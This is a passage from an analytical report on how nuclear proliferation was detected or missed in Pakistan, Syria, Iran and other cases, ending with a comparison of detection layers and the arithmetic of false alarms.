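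NUMEC's founder, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him. The innocent explanation is that a badly run plant lost the uranium in its waste, pipes and floors. Losses continued under a new owner in the 1970s, and regulators traced more than half of one later shortfall to causes such as dust in the flooring and on workers' clothes. Congress's auditors reported in 1978 that they could not determine whether uranium had been diverted, partly because the FBI and CIA had not shared what they knew, and the question is still open. Israel's reactor gave it plutonium in any case, so it could have built weapons without stolen HEU, which would only have enlarged its arsenal or hastened it.

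### Pakistan's bomb and the Afghan war

Pakistan stayed outside the NPT, so it broke no treaty when it built a plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, with the centrifuge designs Khan had taken from the Netherlands. IAEA inspectors visited only Pakistan's declared reactors, but by early 1979 American intelligence knew what Kahuta was for. A 1976 law, the Symington Amendment, banned aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without placing all their nuclear plants under safeguards. President Jimmy Carter applied it to Pakistan in April 1979.

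In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration offered $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters, and Congress suspended the Symington ban.

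In July 1982 Reagan's envoy Vernon Walters showed Zia evidence of Pakistan's purchases for a bomb. Zia denied everything, and Walters reported that Zia either didn't know the facts or was a superb liar. In 1984 Reagan asked Zia not to enrich uranium above 5%. Pakistan soon passed that limit, and American aid continued.

Congress then tried to remove the president's discretion. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, Pakistan could receive aid only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The administration read "possess" narrowly, so Pakistan could have all the components and still qualify if it had not assembled them. The Solarz Amendment, passed the same year, cut off aid to any country that smuggled material for a bomb out of the United States.

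The smuggling law faced a test in 1987, when Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian, tried to buy maraging steel, the alloy used in centrifuge rotors, from a Pennsylvania manufacturer. The company alerted the authorities, customs agents posed as sellers, and a jury convicted him that December. Export controls had worked as intended. In January 1988, Reagan found that the law applied to Pakistan but waived the penalty. Stricter licensing would have caught more cases, but he could have waived the penalty for those too.

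Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no bomb, and most aid stopped, including the delivery of F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for. Intelligence about Pakistan's nuclear progress contributed to the change, as did the end of Pakistan's usefulness in the Afghan war.

Defenders of the policy argued that aid gave Washington influence, and that cutting it off would have damaged the Afghan resistance without stopping the bomb. There was some evidence that a cut-off would not have stopped the bomb. Pakistan had lost half its population when Bangladesh broke away in 1971, India had tested a device three years later, and the sanctions of the 1990s did not make Pakistan disarm. When India tested again in May 1998, President Bill Clinton offered Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif aid and a settlement of the aircraft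 dispute in return for restraint. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. The United States imposed new sanctions, eased them within months and lifted most of the rest after the attacks of September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help for another war in Afghanistan.

The 1990s are a poor guide to what pressure could have done earlier, though, because by then Pakistan had the bomb. Washington had a better chance around 1980, before Kahuta had made any weapon-grade uranium, but gave it up. Even firm pressure might have failed then, because Pakistan, unlike Taiwan in 1988, had something Washington needed. But detection and confirmation had both succeeded, and more evidence would not have made Washington willing to act.

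### How Syria hid a reactor

Syria had belonged to the NPT for decades, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA had been in force since 1992. Inspectors regularly visited its one declared reactor, a small research reactor from China. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Syria Nuclear Overview* gives that reactor's fuel supply as 980 grams of HEU, about a twenty-eighth of a significant quantity. Meanwhile, Syria was building a much larger reactor from about 2001 at Al Kibar, by the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor.

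Syria ignored the rule, adopted after Iraq, that states must report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Syria had no Additional Protocol, but one would have helped only if inspectors had known which site to ask to visit.

Export controls had pushed Syria towards North Korea, a supplier they could not reach. American pressure had helped to block reactor sales by India and Argentina in the 1990s. North Korea belonged to no suppliers' group, and at Yongbyon it had already built a reactor of the type Syria wanted. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) names a North Korean trading company, Namchongang, as a buyer of materials for the project. Syria's atomic energy commission also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. Barite has many ordinary uses, so an order for it would alarm few licensing officers.

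Satellites photographed Syria's reactor, but analysts could not tell what it was. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials said they had suspected nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea for years. In 2005 they received indications of a project in Deir ez-Zor, searched images of the region and found a large box-shaped building in a canyon. They had good images only from after the exterior was complete. The Syrians had added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The building had no cooling tower because pipes brought water from the river to an underground tank.

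### The photographs and the raid

In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Israel had similar pictures. Calcalist's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* repeats a New Yorker report that Israeli agents copied them that March from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's atomic energy agency, while he was at a meeting in Vienna. Israel had not confirmed this. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert took Israel's intelligence to Washington in April, according to Israel Hayom (2018).

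The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and a pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, both closely resembling those at Yongbyon. American analysts tied the pictures to the building by matching windows, ducts and holes in the walls to satellite images. The building had no power lines to carry electricity away. At the Yongbyon reactor's usual rate, Syria would have needed about a year and a half to make one significant quantity of plutonium.

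Analysts were sure that the site held a reactor, but Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) cites a Washington Post report that they had only "low confidence" that it was part of a wider bomb programme. They had not identified a reprocessing plant. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the site, preferring diplomacy. Olmert feared that Syria would use the delay to start the reactor, after which an attack could spread radioactive material. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, but Israel did not admit the raid until March 2018.

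Neither Israel nor the United States told the IAEA before the bombing. American officials gave it the evidence in April 2008, saying that earlier publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. The agency's head complained that countries had withheld the information and used force before inspectors could establish the facts. With the photographs, inspectors could have made a strong request to visit the site in the spring of 2007, and a visit would have preserved evidence that the bombing helped to destroy. But North Korea had refused a similar request in 1993, and Syria needed only weeks or months to finish the reactor. By bombing it, Israel avoided the risk that Syria would also refuse and complete it.

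### Uranium dust and Syrian denials

Syria removed equipment under tarpaulins, blew up what remained on 10 October 2007 and buried it. President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused to let them return.

The inspectors' samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) calls this improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution. The isotopes also count against Syria's explanation, since the uranium was natural and uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium.

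Syria's other explanations fitted the evidence no better. It said the pumps on the river served a water treatment plant 5 km away, but it connected them to that plant only after the raid. The pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, far more than a missile building would need. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The atomic energy commission cancelled the remaining barite deliveries after the bombing.

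In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. On 9 June the Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, over the objections of Russia and China. The Council took no action, and Syria was already sliding into civil war. The IAEA also had the legal power to demand a special inspection but was never willing to use it. If Syria had refused one, the matter would have gone to the same divided Council.

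### What the new government opened

In 2024, Assad let inspectors take samples at three places linked to the reactor. At one, they found many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into oxide (Arms Control Association, 2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December. The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised unrestricted access in June 2025, and on 17 July 2026 his government told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material.

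The store was outside Damascus. Israel and the United States had been watching a site they called "Site 99" for two years, and Israeli officials told Axios that it held material from the reactor project (*UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told reporters that inspectors had to tear down walls in August to reach the uranium. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods made in Syria (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). That is seven significant quantities, undeclared for about two decades in a country under full safeguards. The rods could have filled a reactor core the size of Yongbyon's, which holds 50 tonnes.

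Syria also excavated the bombed site and uncovered a cooling system that matched a reactor's. In its report of 1 September 2026, 19 years after the raid, the IAEA treated the building's purpose as confirmed. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the agency also linked one of the related locations to planned reprocessing, which helps fill the gap in the evidence that made American analysts cautious in 2007. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

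On 9 September the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. But the Institute for Science and International Security said the findings did not cover the full extent of the reprocessing project or of North Korea's help (quoted in Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Grossi said he had no mandate to investigate the North Korean link further.

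Syria differs from Israel and Pakistan because a government was ready to act as soon as it knew about the reactor, so earlier detection would have left time for an inspection before the reactor could start. Stronger inspection rights alone would have changed little, since nobody had told the IAEA where the reactor was.

The uranium will stay in Syria under seals and cameras. Stricker and Sharawi (2026) object in *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* that Syria has no current technical need for the metal or the graphite stored with the project's remains. The immediate risk is small because Syria has no reactor that could turn the metal into plutonium, but removing the metal would spare inspectors from guarding it under the next government.

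## Iran from the 2002 disclosure to the loss of inspection access

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's Board closed its case against Syria and voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The agency had once known far more about Iran's nuclear programme than about Syria's. From 2016 to early 2021, its inspectors could track Iranian uranium from the mill to the centrifuge and count centrifuge rotors as workers made them. By the end of 2026, they did not know the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium or its newest enrichment plant.

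### Who found Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. It correctly said that the Arak plant would make heavy water, but described Natanz as a factory for reactor fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite pictures of Natanz and identified it as a centrifuge plant.

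The group credits its own sources inside Iran. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis argues that American intelligence was already watching Natanz and had told the IAEA about it, while some journalists have reported that the exiles got their information from Israel. These accounts can all be partly true, because an intelligence service could have found the plant before the exiles published it. None of them attributes the discovery to inspectors or export licensing, although Iran had been buying from Khan's network since the late 1980s.

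Iran had not broken its safeguards agreement by building the plant unannounced, because the 180-day rule still applied to Iran and no uranium had arrived. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, planned to visit in October 2002 but did not get in until February 2003. He saw about 160 finished centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls meant for some 50,000 more. Iran then accepted the newer early-notice rule.

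### Dust that contradicted Iran's account

Iran told inspectors that it had developed its centrifuges from published information and had never tested them with uranium. But in the spring of 2003, before the Natanz plant had received any uranium, inspectors wiped surfaces there with cloths and picked up particles of highly enriched uranium. They also asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had developed the centrifuges. Iran made them wait until August, and by then workers had renovated the building, but laboratories still found enriched uranium in the samples.

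In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas, which it had imported from China in 1991 and never reported. It also changed its account, saying that some centrifuge parts had come from abroad already contaminated with HEU. Pakistan gave the agency centrifuge parts for comparison in 2005, and the results supported this explanation for most of the particles. The dust therefore disproved Iran's first account but did not show that Iran had made HEU.

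The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, three years after Natanz became public, and reported it to the Security Council the following February. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a halt to enrichment. Iran had applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily since December 2003 but stopped when the Board reported the country to the Council. The Council passed six resolutions on the programme between 2006 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

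### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American officials said that they had been tracking the plant for several years and that Iran had written because it had learned that the plant had been discovered.

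Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. With Iran's basic machines, a plant that size would take roughly 40 years to enrich the uranium a large power station uses in one year, which made a civil purpose hard to believe. Iran said it did not have to notify the agency earlier because it had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007. The agency replied that a state cannot change that arrangement alone.

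National intelligence agencies found the Fordow plant. The IAEA learned of it before anyone bombed it, which had not been the case with Syria's reactor. Inspectors first visited in October 2009, when the plant held no centrifuges, and were already making regular visits when Iran started enriching uranium there in 2011.

### How the 2015 deal combined the layers

The 2015 deal limited Iran's declared plants and was also meant to prevent another secret enrichment plant like Fordow. A hidden centrifuge plant gives off few detectable signals, so the negotiators focused on the materials and equipment it would need.

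Every centrifuge needs a rotor, and Iran's basic model also needs bellows, the flexible joints between sections of the rotor. Iran had to declare its stock of both and let inspectors use cameras and seals to check what its workshops made for 20 years. It also had to let them follow uranium concentrate from the mills for 25 years. To supply a secret plant, Iran would also have had to hide a workshop and a source of uranium. At Natanz, instruments on the pipes measured the enrichment of the gas continuously, so inspectors did not have to wait for laboratory results.

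A procurement channel covered Iran's purchases abroad. For ten years, any state that wanted to sell Iran an item on the suppliers' trigger or dual-use lists needed the Security Council's approval. The parties to the nuclear deal reviewed each proposed sale first, which normally took 20 working days. Iran had to let the IAEA see where it used trigger-list items and let the exporting state check how it used dual-use items. Buying listed goods outside the channel was a breach whether or not anyone could prove that they were for a weapon.

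The deal also set deadlines for access to suspect sites. If Iran and the agency could not settle a request within 14 days, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, and none had a veto, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Russia, China and Iran.

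Critics said that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up. This objection was weak for work with uranium, since traces had survived months of delay and a renovation at Kalaye. It was stronger for weapons work without nuclear material, such as computer modelling or tests of explosives, because Iran could remove the evidence within days.

### What inspectors verified, and what they lost

The IAEA reported every quarter from early 2016 that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water. President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran did not begin to exceed the main limits until July 2019.

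The extra monitoring lasted longer. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons work, and Iran blamed Israel. Parliament responded with a law requiring the government to end the extra monitoring unless sanctions were lifted. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the early-notice rule, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. The cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and said it would hand them over only if sanctions were lifted.

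That June, saboteurs damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran. Iran removed the cameras there, and the recording from one wrecked camera was missing. Rafael Grossi told the Board that his agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined", in a statement quoted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. By November, according to The Jerusalem Post, he was complaining that Iran had broken a September agreement to let inspectors restore monitoring at Karaj. Iran allowed new cameras in December but removed 27 from sites across the country in June 2022, after the Board criticised it for not cooperating.

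Ordinary safeguards continued at the declared enrichment plants. In January 2023 inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow found that operators had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way Iran had not declared. Samples contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared nothing above 60%. Iran said the higher enrichment was an unintended fluctuation. The agency could still catch such a change inside a declared plant, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making for use elsewhere.

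Iran cut inspectors' access only after the United States had restored sanctions. On monitoring, this counts against the argument by Trump and his supporters that the deal was failing anyway because its limits would expire. But Iran chose to cut the checks on centrifuge production, which were the best protection against a secret plant.

### The stolen archive

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files about Iran's past weapons work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them that April, eight days before President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal. The documents described a project, which Iran had halted in 2003, to build five nuclear warheads. Iran said the documents were forgeries.

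The agency had closed its earlier inquiry in December 2015 after concluding that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. The archive and other information led it to open a new investigation into four places that Iran had never declared. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates this investigation from 2019. Inspectors got into three of the sites in 2019 and 2020, and their samples pointed to nuclear material and contaminated equipment from the old programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Iran had removed containers from one site, a warehouse at Turquzabad, before the inspectors arrived, but uranium particles remained.

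The samples gave the agency evidence that did not depend on trusting Israel. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* summarises the agency's May 2025 report as finding clear evidence of safeguards violations but none of a current secret weapons programme. Opponents of the deal were right that Iran had hidden material while it negotiated, and supporters were right that the hidden weapons work was about 20 years old. But because Iran did not explain where the material had gone, the agency could not vouch for the rest of Iran's declaration.

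### June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over these undeclared places. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Inspectors asked to see it immediately, and Iran agreed. The visit was due on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the agency cancelled the visit. Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the new plant probably did not prompt it.

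The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of the month. Its last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June, came to 9,875 kg, of which 834 kg was in other chemical forms and the rest was hexafluoride gas:

| Enrichment | Uranium in hexafluoride | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 0.6 |
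| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of the most enriched uranium. It estimated the other 8 kg, partly from the plants' past operating records.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that were known to be running, and left inspectors unable to monitor the material they had been measuring there. About 100 advanced centrifuges could turn part of the 60% stock into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in three months. Supporters of the strikes argue that the uranium is of little use without centrifuges to enrich it further, but nobody outside Iran knows how many it had in storage.

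### A second war and a missing plant

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. In September, Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites. Iran ended the agreement in November, when the Board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power station in early construction, but none of the bombed ones. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%.

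American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February, with Grossi present as an adviser. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. The strikes damaged a heavy-water plant, entrance buildings at Natanz, and a structure 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station.

In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections went ahead only at Bushehr, which inspectors had visited at the start of June and visited again in September. In August Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out visits to the bombed sites until there was a protocol for wartime inspections (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*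 (2026)).

On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnel network, where Grossi thinks much of the 60% uranium is also located. It would be especially worrying if the plant and its feed material were in the same tunnels, but no inspector has confirmed that either is there. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency also said it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. By early December the gap in verification was almost 18 months, compared with the agency's one-month goal for HEU.

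### Why the gap is hard to repair

While continuity of knowledge lasts, an inspector who finds a seal intact can rely on the last measurement of the cylinder behind it. Once continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure everything again, and the new measurements show only what is there now.

If Iran opened the tunnels and inspectors found 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Iran could plausibly say that the bombing had burst some cylinders. Escaped uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and settles as dust, so samples from the rubble could show that some had leaked but not how much. Inspectors could not tell an accidental loss from a diversion, and Iran could not prove its account even if it were true.

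The material is also easy to move. The whole stock of 60% enriched uranium amounts to about 650 kg of hexafluoride, which would fill only about 130 litres as a solid, although it has to be split among small cylinders to avoid a chain reaction.

Centrifuges pose a harder problem because inspectors have no reliable starting figure after February 2021. They would have to estimate one from workshop records, purchases of steel and carbon fibre, and the machines they can still count, many of which are now wreckage. If Iran had made 10,000 centrifuges in that time and the estimate were wrong by 5%, 500 could be missing. If fed with the 60% uranium, 500 advanced centrifuges could produce enough material for a bomb in under three weeks.

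A cooperative government can help inspectors fill much of such a gap. After South Africa gave up its bombs, it opened the operating records of its enrichment plant, and inspectors found that its declared HEU was broadly consistent with them. But South Africa's plant was intact, and its government wanted inspectors to believe it.

### The argument over access

Iran says it cannot admit inspectors to sites that its enemies have bombed and may bomb again. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board in 2025 that the attacks had caused the situation (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025). In November 2026 he said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). That month Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat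 of attack, but promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

Iranian officials also accuse the agency of letting confidential information reach Israel, which killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. No independent evidence has confirmed such a leak. Even if the agency has leaked nothing, Iran has a reason to worry, because an inspection report on which halls had survived would help an attacker choose targets.

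The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Iran is legally obliged to grant access. In their September statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they argued that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances and that no technical or safety reason currently prevented inspections. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they repeated the second point in November and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi had already told Iran in February that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

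The Western governments have the better legal case. Iran remains in the NPT, and its safeguards agreement requires it to report on the affected material without delay. But one of the four governments has bombed the sites twice, the second time two days after a round of talks, and the lack of a technical obstacle to compliance does not address Iran's fear of another attack. The agency's General Conference has also resolved that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, which the four governments did not mention in their September statement.

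Iran's safety argument does not justify everything it has refused. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design papers at an office in Tehran, so that no inspector would have to go near a bombed site. By November Iran had still not shown it the papers. Iran may have withheld them for fear of a leak, since the drawings could reveal where the plant is.

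## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Iran bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network for about 15 years before the world heard of Natanz. That is the longest delay in the table below, which counts the years from the start of the secret work to the first sign that somebody took seriously (the alarm), and then to conclusive evidence (confirmation). For India, the count starts when its Canadian-supplied reactor began operating. The starting dates are rough, and Taiwan's is unknown. The table omits Tokai and Sellafield because no evidence of theft emerged there.

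| Case | First layer to fail | First alarm | Confirmation | Years to alarm / confirmation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, from 1957 | Export controls | American businessman | CIA assessment | 3 / 11 | Bomb, which Washington accepted |
| India, from 1960 | Export controls | Signs noticed by Canada | The 1974 test | 8 / 14 | Bomb |
| Urenco theft, from 1974 | Personnel vetting | Colleague and security officer | Pakistan's enrichment project | 1 / 5 | Khan escaped |
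| Pakistan, from 1976 | Know-how restrictions | Orders noticed by Britain | American intelligence | under 1 / 3 | Bomb |
| Taiwan | Inspections | CIA informant | Same informant | unknown | Stopped under American pressure |
| Iraq, from 1981 | Inspections | Defector, reconnaissance photographs | Inspectors | 10 / 10 | Dismantled after a war |
| Iran, from the late 1980s | Export controls | Exiles or foreign intelligence | Inspectors | about 15 / 16 | Unresolved |
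| North Korea, from 1989 | Inspections | American satellites | Inspectors' samples | under 1 / 3 | Freeze, then bomb |
| Podolsk, 1992 | Material accounting | Chance arrest | Police search | under 1 / under 1 | Uranium recovered |
| Libya, from 1997 | Export controls | Informants in the network | Seized cargo | 6 / 6 | Programme given up |
| South Korea, from 2000 | Inspections | Government's own declaration | IAEA inquiry | 4 / 4 | Work had already stopped |
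| Syria, from 2001 | Export controls | American intelligence | Photographs from inside | 4 / 6 | Israel bombed the reactor |

Export controls failed first in five of the 12 cases and inspections in four, so no single layer was always the weak one. In the 11 cases with dates, the median delay was four years to the alarm and six to confirmation.

Earlier suspicion did not lead to better outcomes. Other governments suspected Pakistan and North Korea within about a year, and both built bombs. Suspicion of Syria and Libya took several years longer, and neither got one. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski 2018) draws a similar conclusion from eight case histories that former officials helped to check. When Washington failed to act, it usually had timely intelligence but ranked other goals higher or saw no good way to intervene.

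Sokolski also explains why the United States sometimes moved fast. After the State Department denied that American heavy water had helped make India's first bomb, Congress discovered that it had, and passed a stricter law in 1978. When evidence of a South Korean weapons project appeared in the late 1970s, the White House did not want to be embarrassed again and applied pressure almost at once. Sokolski overstates the Israeli example by treating it as settled that Israel stole American uranium and tested a device. But the United States knew enough about Dimona by 1968 to support his point without either claim.

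### Who raised the alarm and who confirmed it

In eight of the 12 cases, the first warning came from outside the formal layers. It came from spies, satellites, defectors or exiles in six cases, from a businessman in Israel's case, and by luck at Podolsk. India and Pakistan are harder to classify, because supplier governments noticed something odd about a customer. Only two cases were discovered through a formal layer, the Urenco theft through staff security in Amsterdam and South Korea's laser work through the Additional Protocol.

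This pattern applies mainly to secret plants. The formal layers were better at catching misuse of declared material or declared plants. Euratom's accounts revealed that the Scheersberg A's uranium had never reached Italy, and inspectors found the undeclared centrifuge connections at Fordow in 2023.

Inspections also help the intelligence services that are credited with detecting secret programmes. Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War estimates by American, British and German agencies, writes in Good Authority that intelligence tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only audit records at declared plants make secret work harder to conceal. The political scientist Nicholas Miller finds that having a civil nuclear programme makes a country's weapons programme more likely to be detected. Detecting a programme is still easier than assessing it, and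 Bollfrass found that estimates were least accurate for the largest and most complex programmes.

Inspectors were much better at confirming suspected nuclear activity than at discovering it. They supplied the decisive evidence in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, and in Syria their samples gave other governments a reason to believe an American and Israeli accusation. In all four countries they knew which place to visit and could wipe surfaces there to collect samples. By contrast, the Americans who toured Dimona could go only where their hosts took them.

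Most of the evidence that inspectors can date a breach comes from North Korea, where americium pointed to three separate reprocessing campaigns. In Iran, inspectors needed about two years to explain where most of the enriched uranium dust had come from.

### Reforms that fitted the last failure

Most reforms closely matched the failure that prompted them. After India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion, suppliers demanded that buyers promise not to use their exports for nuclear explosions of any kind. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, the IAEA gained wider access and began routine sampling, and suppliers listed dual-use goods. After Khan's network came to light, the Security Council ordered every state to control exports. Carl Robichaud, who runs grants on nuclear risk, finds this encouraging and argues in the magazine Asterisk that weak rules can become strong ones, although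 this took three decades and several shocks.

Each reform also left other routes open. The rules that followed India's test covered specialised nuclear equipment, but not the general industrial goods that Iraq bought. After suppliers added many of those goods to their control lists, Khan's associates had parts made in Malaysia, which was not in the suppliers' group, and Syria turned to North Korea.

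Some failures led to no effective reform. Governments could write a new rule when the old one had a gap, but a rule helped less when they had known about a programme and chosen to tolerate it, as Congress found when it tried to make the president act on Pakistan. NPT members have never agreed how to treat a withdrawal like North Korea's. Khan's theft led to no international check on know-how comparable to the one on plutonium.

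### When layers add up

Suppose three layers each detect half of all breaches, and their misses are independent. All three then miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of breaches, so together they detect 87.5%. But if all three rely on the same declaration by the state, they may miss exactly the same breaches, in which case they detect 50% together, the same as one layer alone.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. Suppose 40% of breaches happen at undeclared sites, which none of the three layers covers, and each layer detects half of all breaches. Each layer must then catch five-sixths of the breaches at declared sites. Together the three catch 59.7% of all breaches, and a fourth layer of the same kind would raise the total only to just under 60%. A fourth layer that detected only 30% of breaches, but worked equally well at declared and undeclared sites, would raise it to 72%.

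In Iraq before 1991, material accounting and inspections shared a weakness. Both started from Iraq's own list of sites and material, so neither could reveal Tarmiya. At Podolsk, Smirnov handled the uranium and also kept its records, so he was able to defeat two checks by himself.

In North Korea in 1992, by contrast, dust from the glove boxes, isotopes in the waste and satellite photographs of buried buildings all cast doubt on the country's declaration, and falsifying one kind of evidence would not have changed the others. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal aimed for the same effect with separate checks on uranium, centrifuge rotors and foreign purchases.

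Layers can detect more breaches than they would if their misses were independent, provided one covers what another misses. If half of all breaches were diversions from declared plants and half took place in secret plants, a perfect check for either kind would detect only half of all breaches, but the two checks together would detect them all. States study the checks before choosing a route, however, as Iraq did in 1990. Detection rates measured against careless cheats will therefore overstate the chance of catching careful ones.

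Adding layers also increases false alarms. Suppose each of three independent layers detects 50% of violators and gives a false alarm for 5% of honest states. If an alarm from any one layer counts, the three together detect 87.5% of violators but also flag about 14% of honest states. Requiring two layers to agree reduces the share of honest states flagged to 0.7%, but it also reduces detection to 50%.

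### The false alarm over Iraq

The United States and Britain went to war in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that no longer existed. The IAEA told the Security Council in January 2003 that by the time inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British bombing, they had removed all its plutonium and highly enriched uranium and dismantled the means of making more. For the next four years they returned only once a year, to check sealed lower-grade uranium.

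In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One reason was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which could have served as centrifuge rotors. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought the tubes were for artillery rockets.

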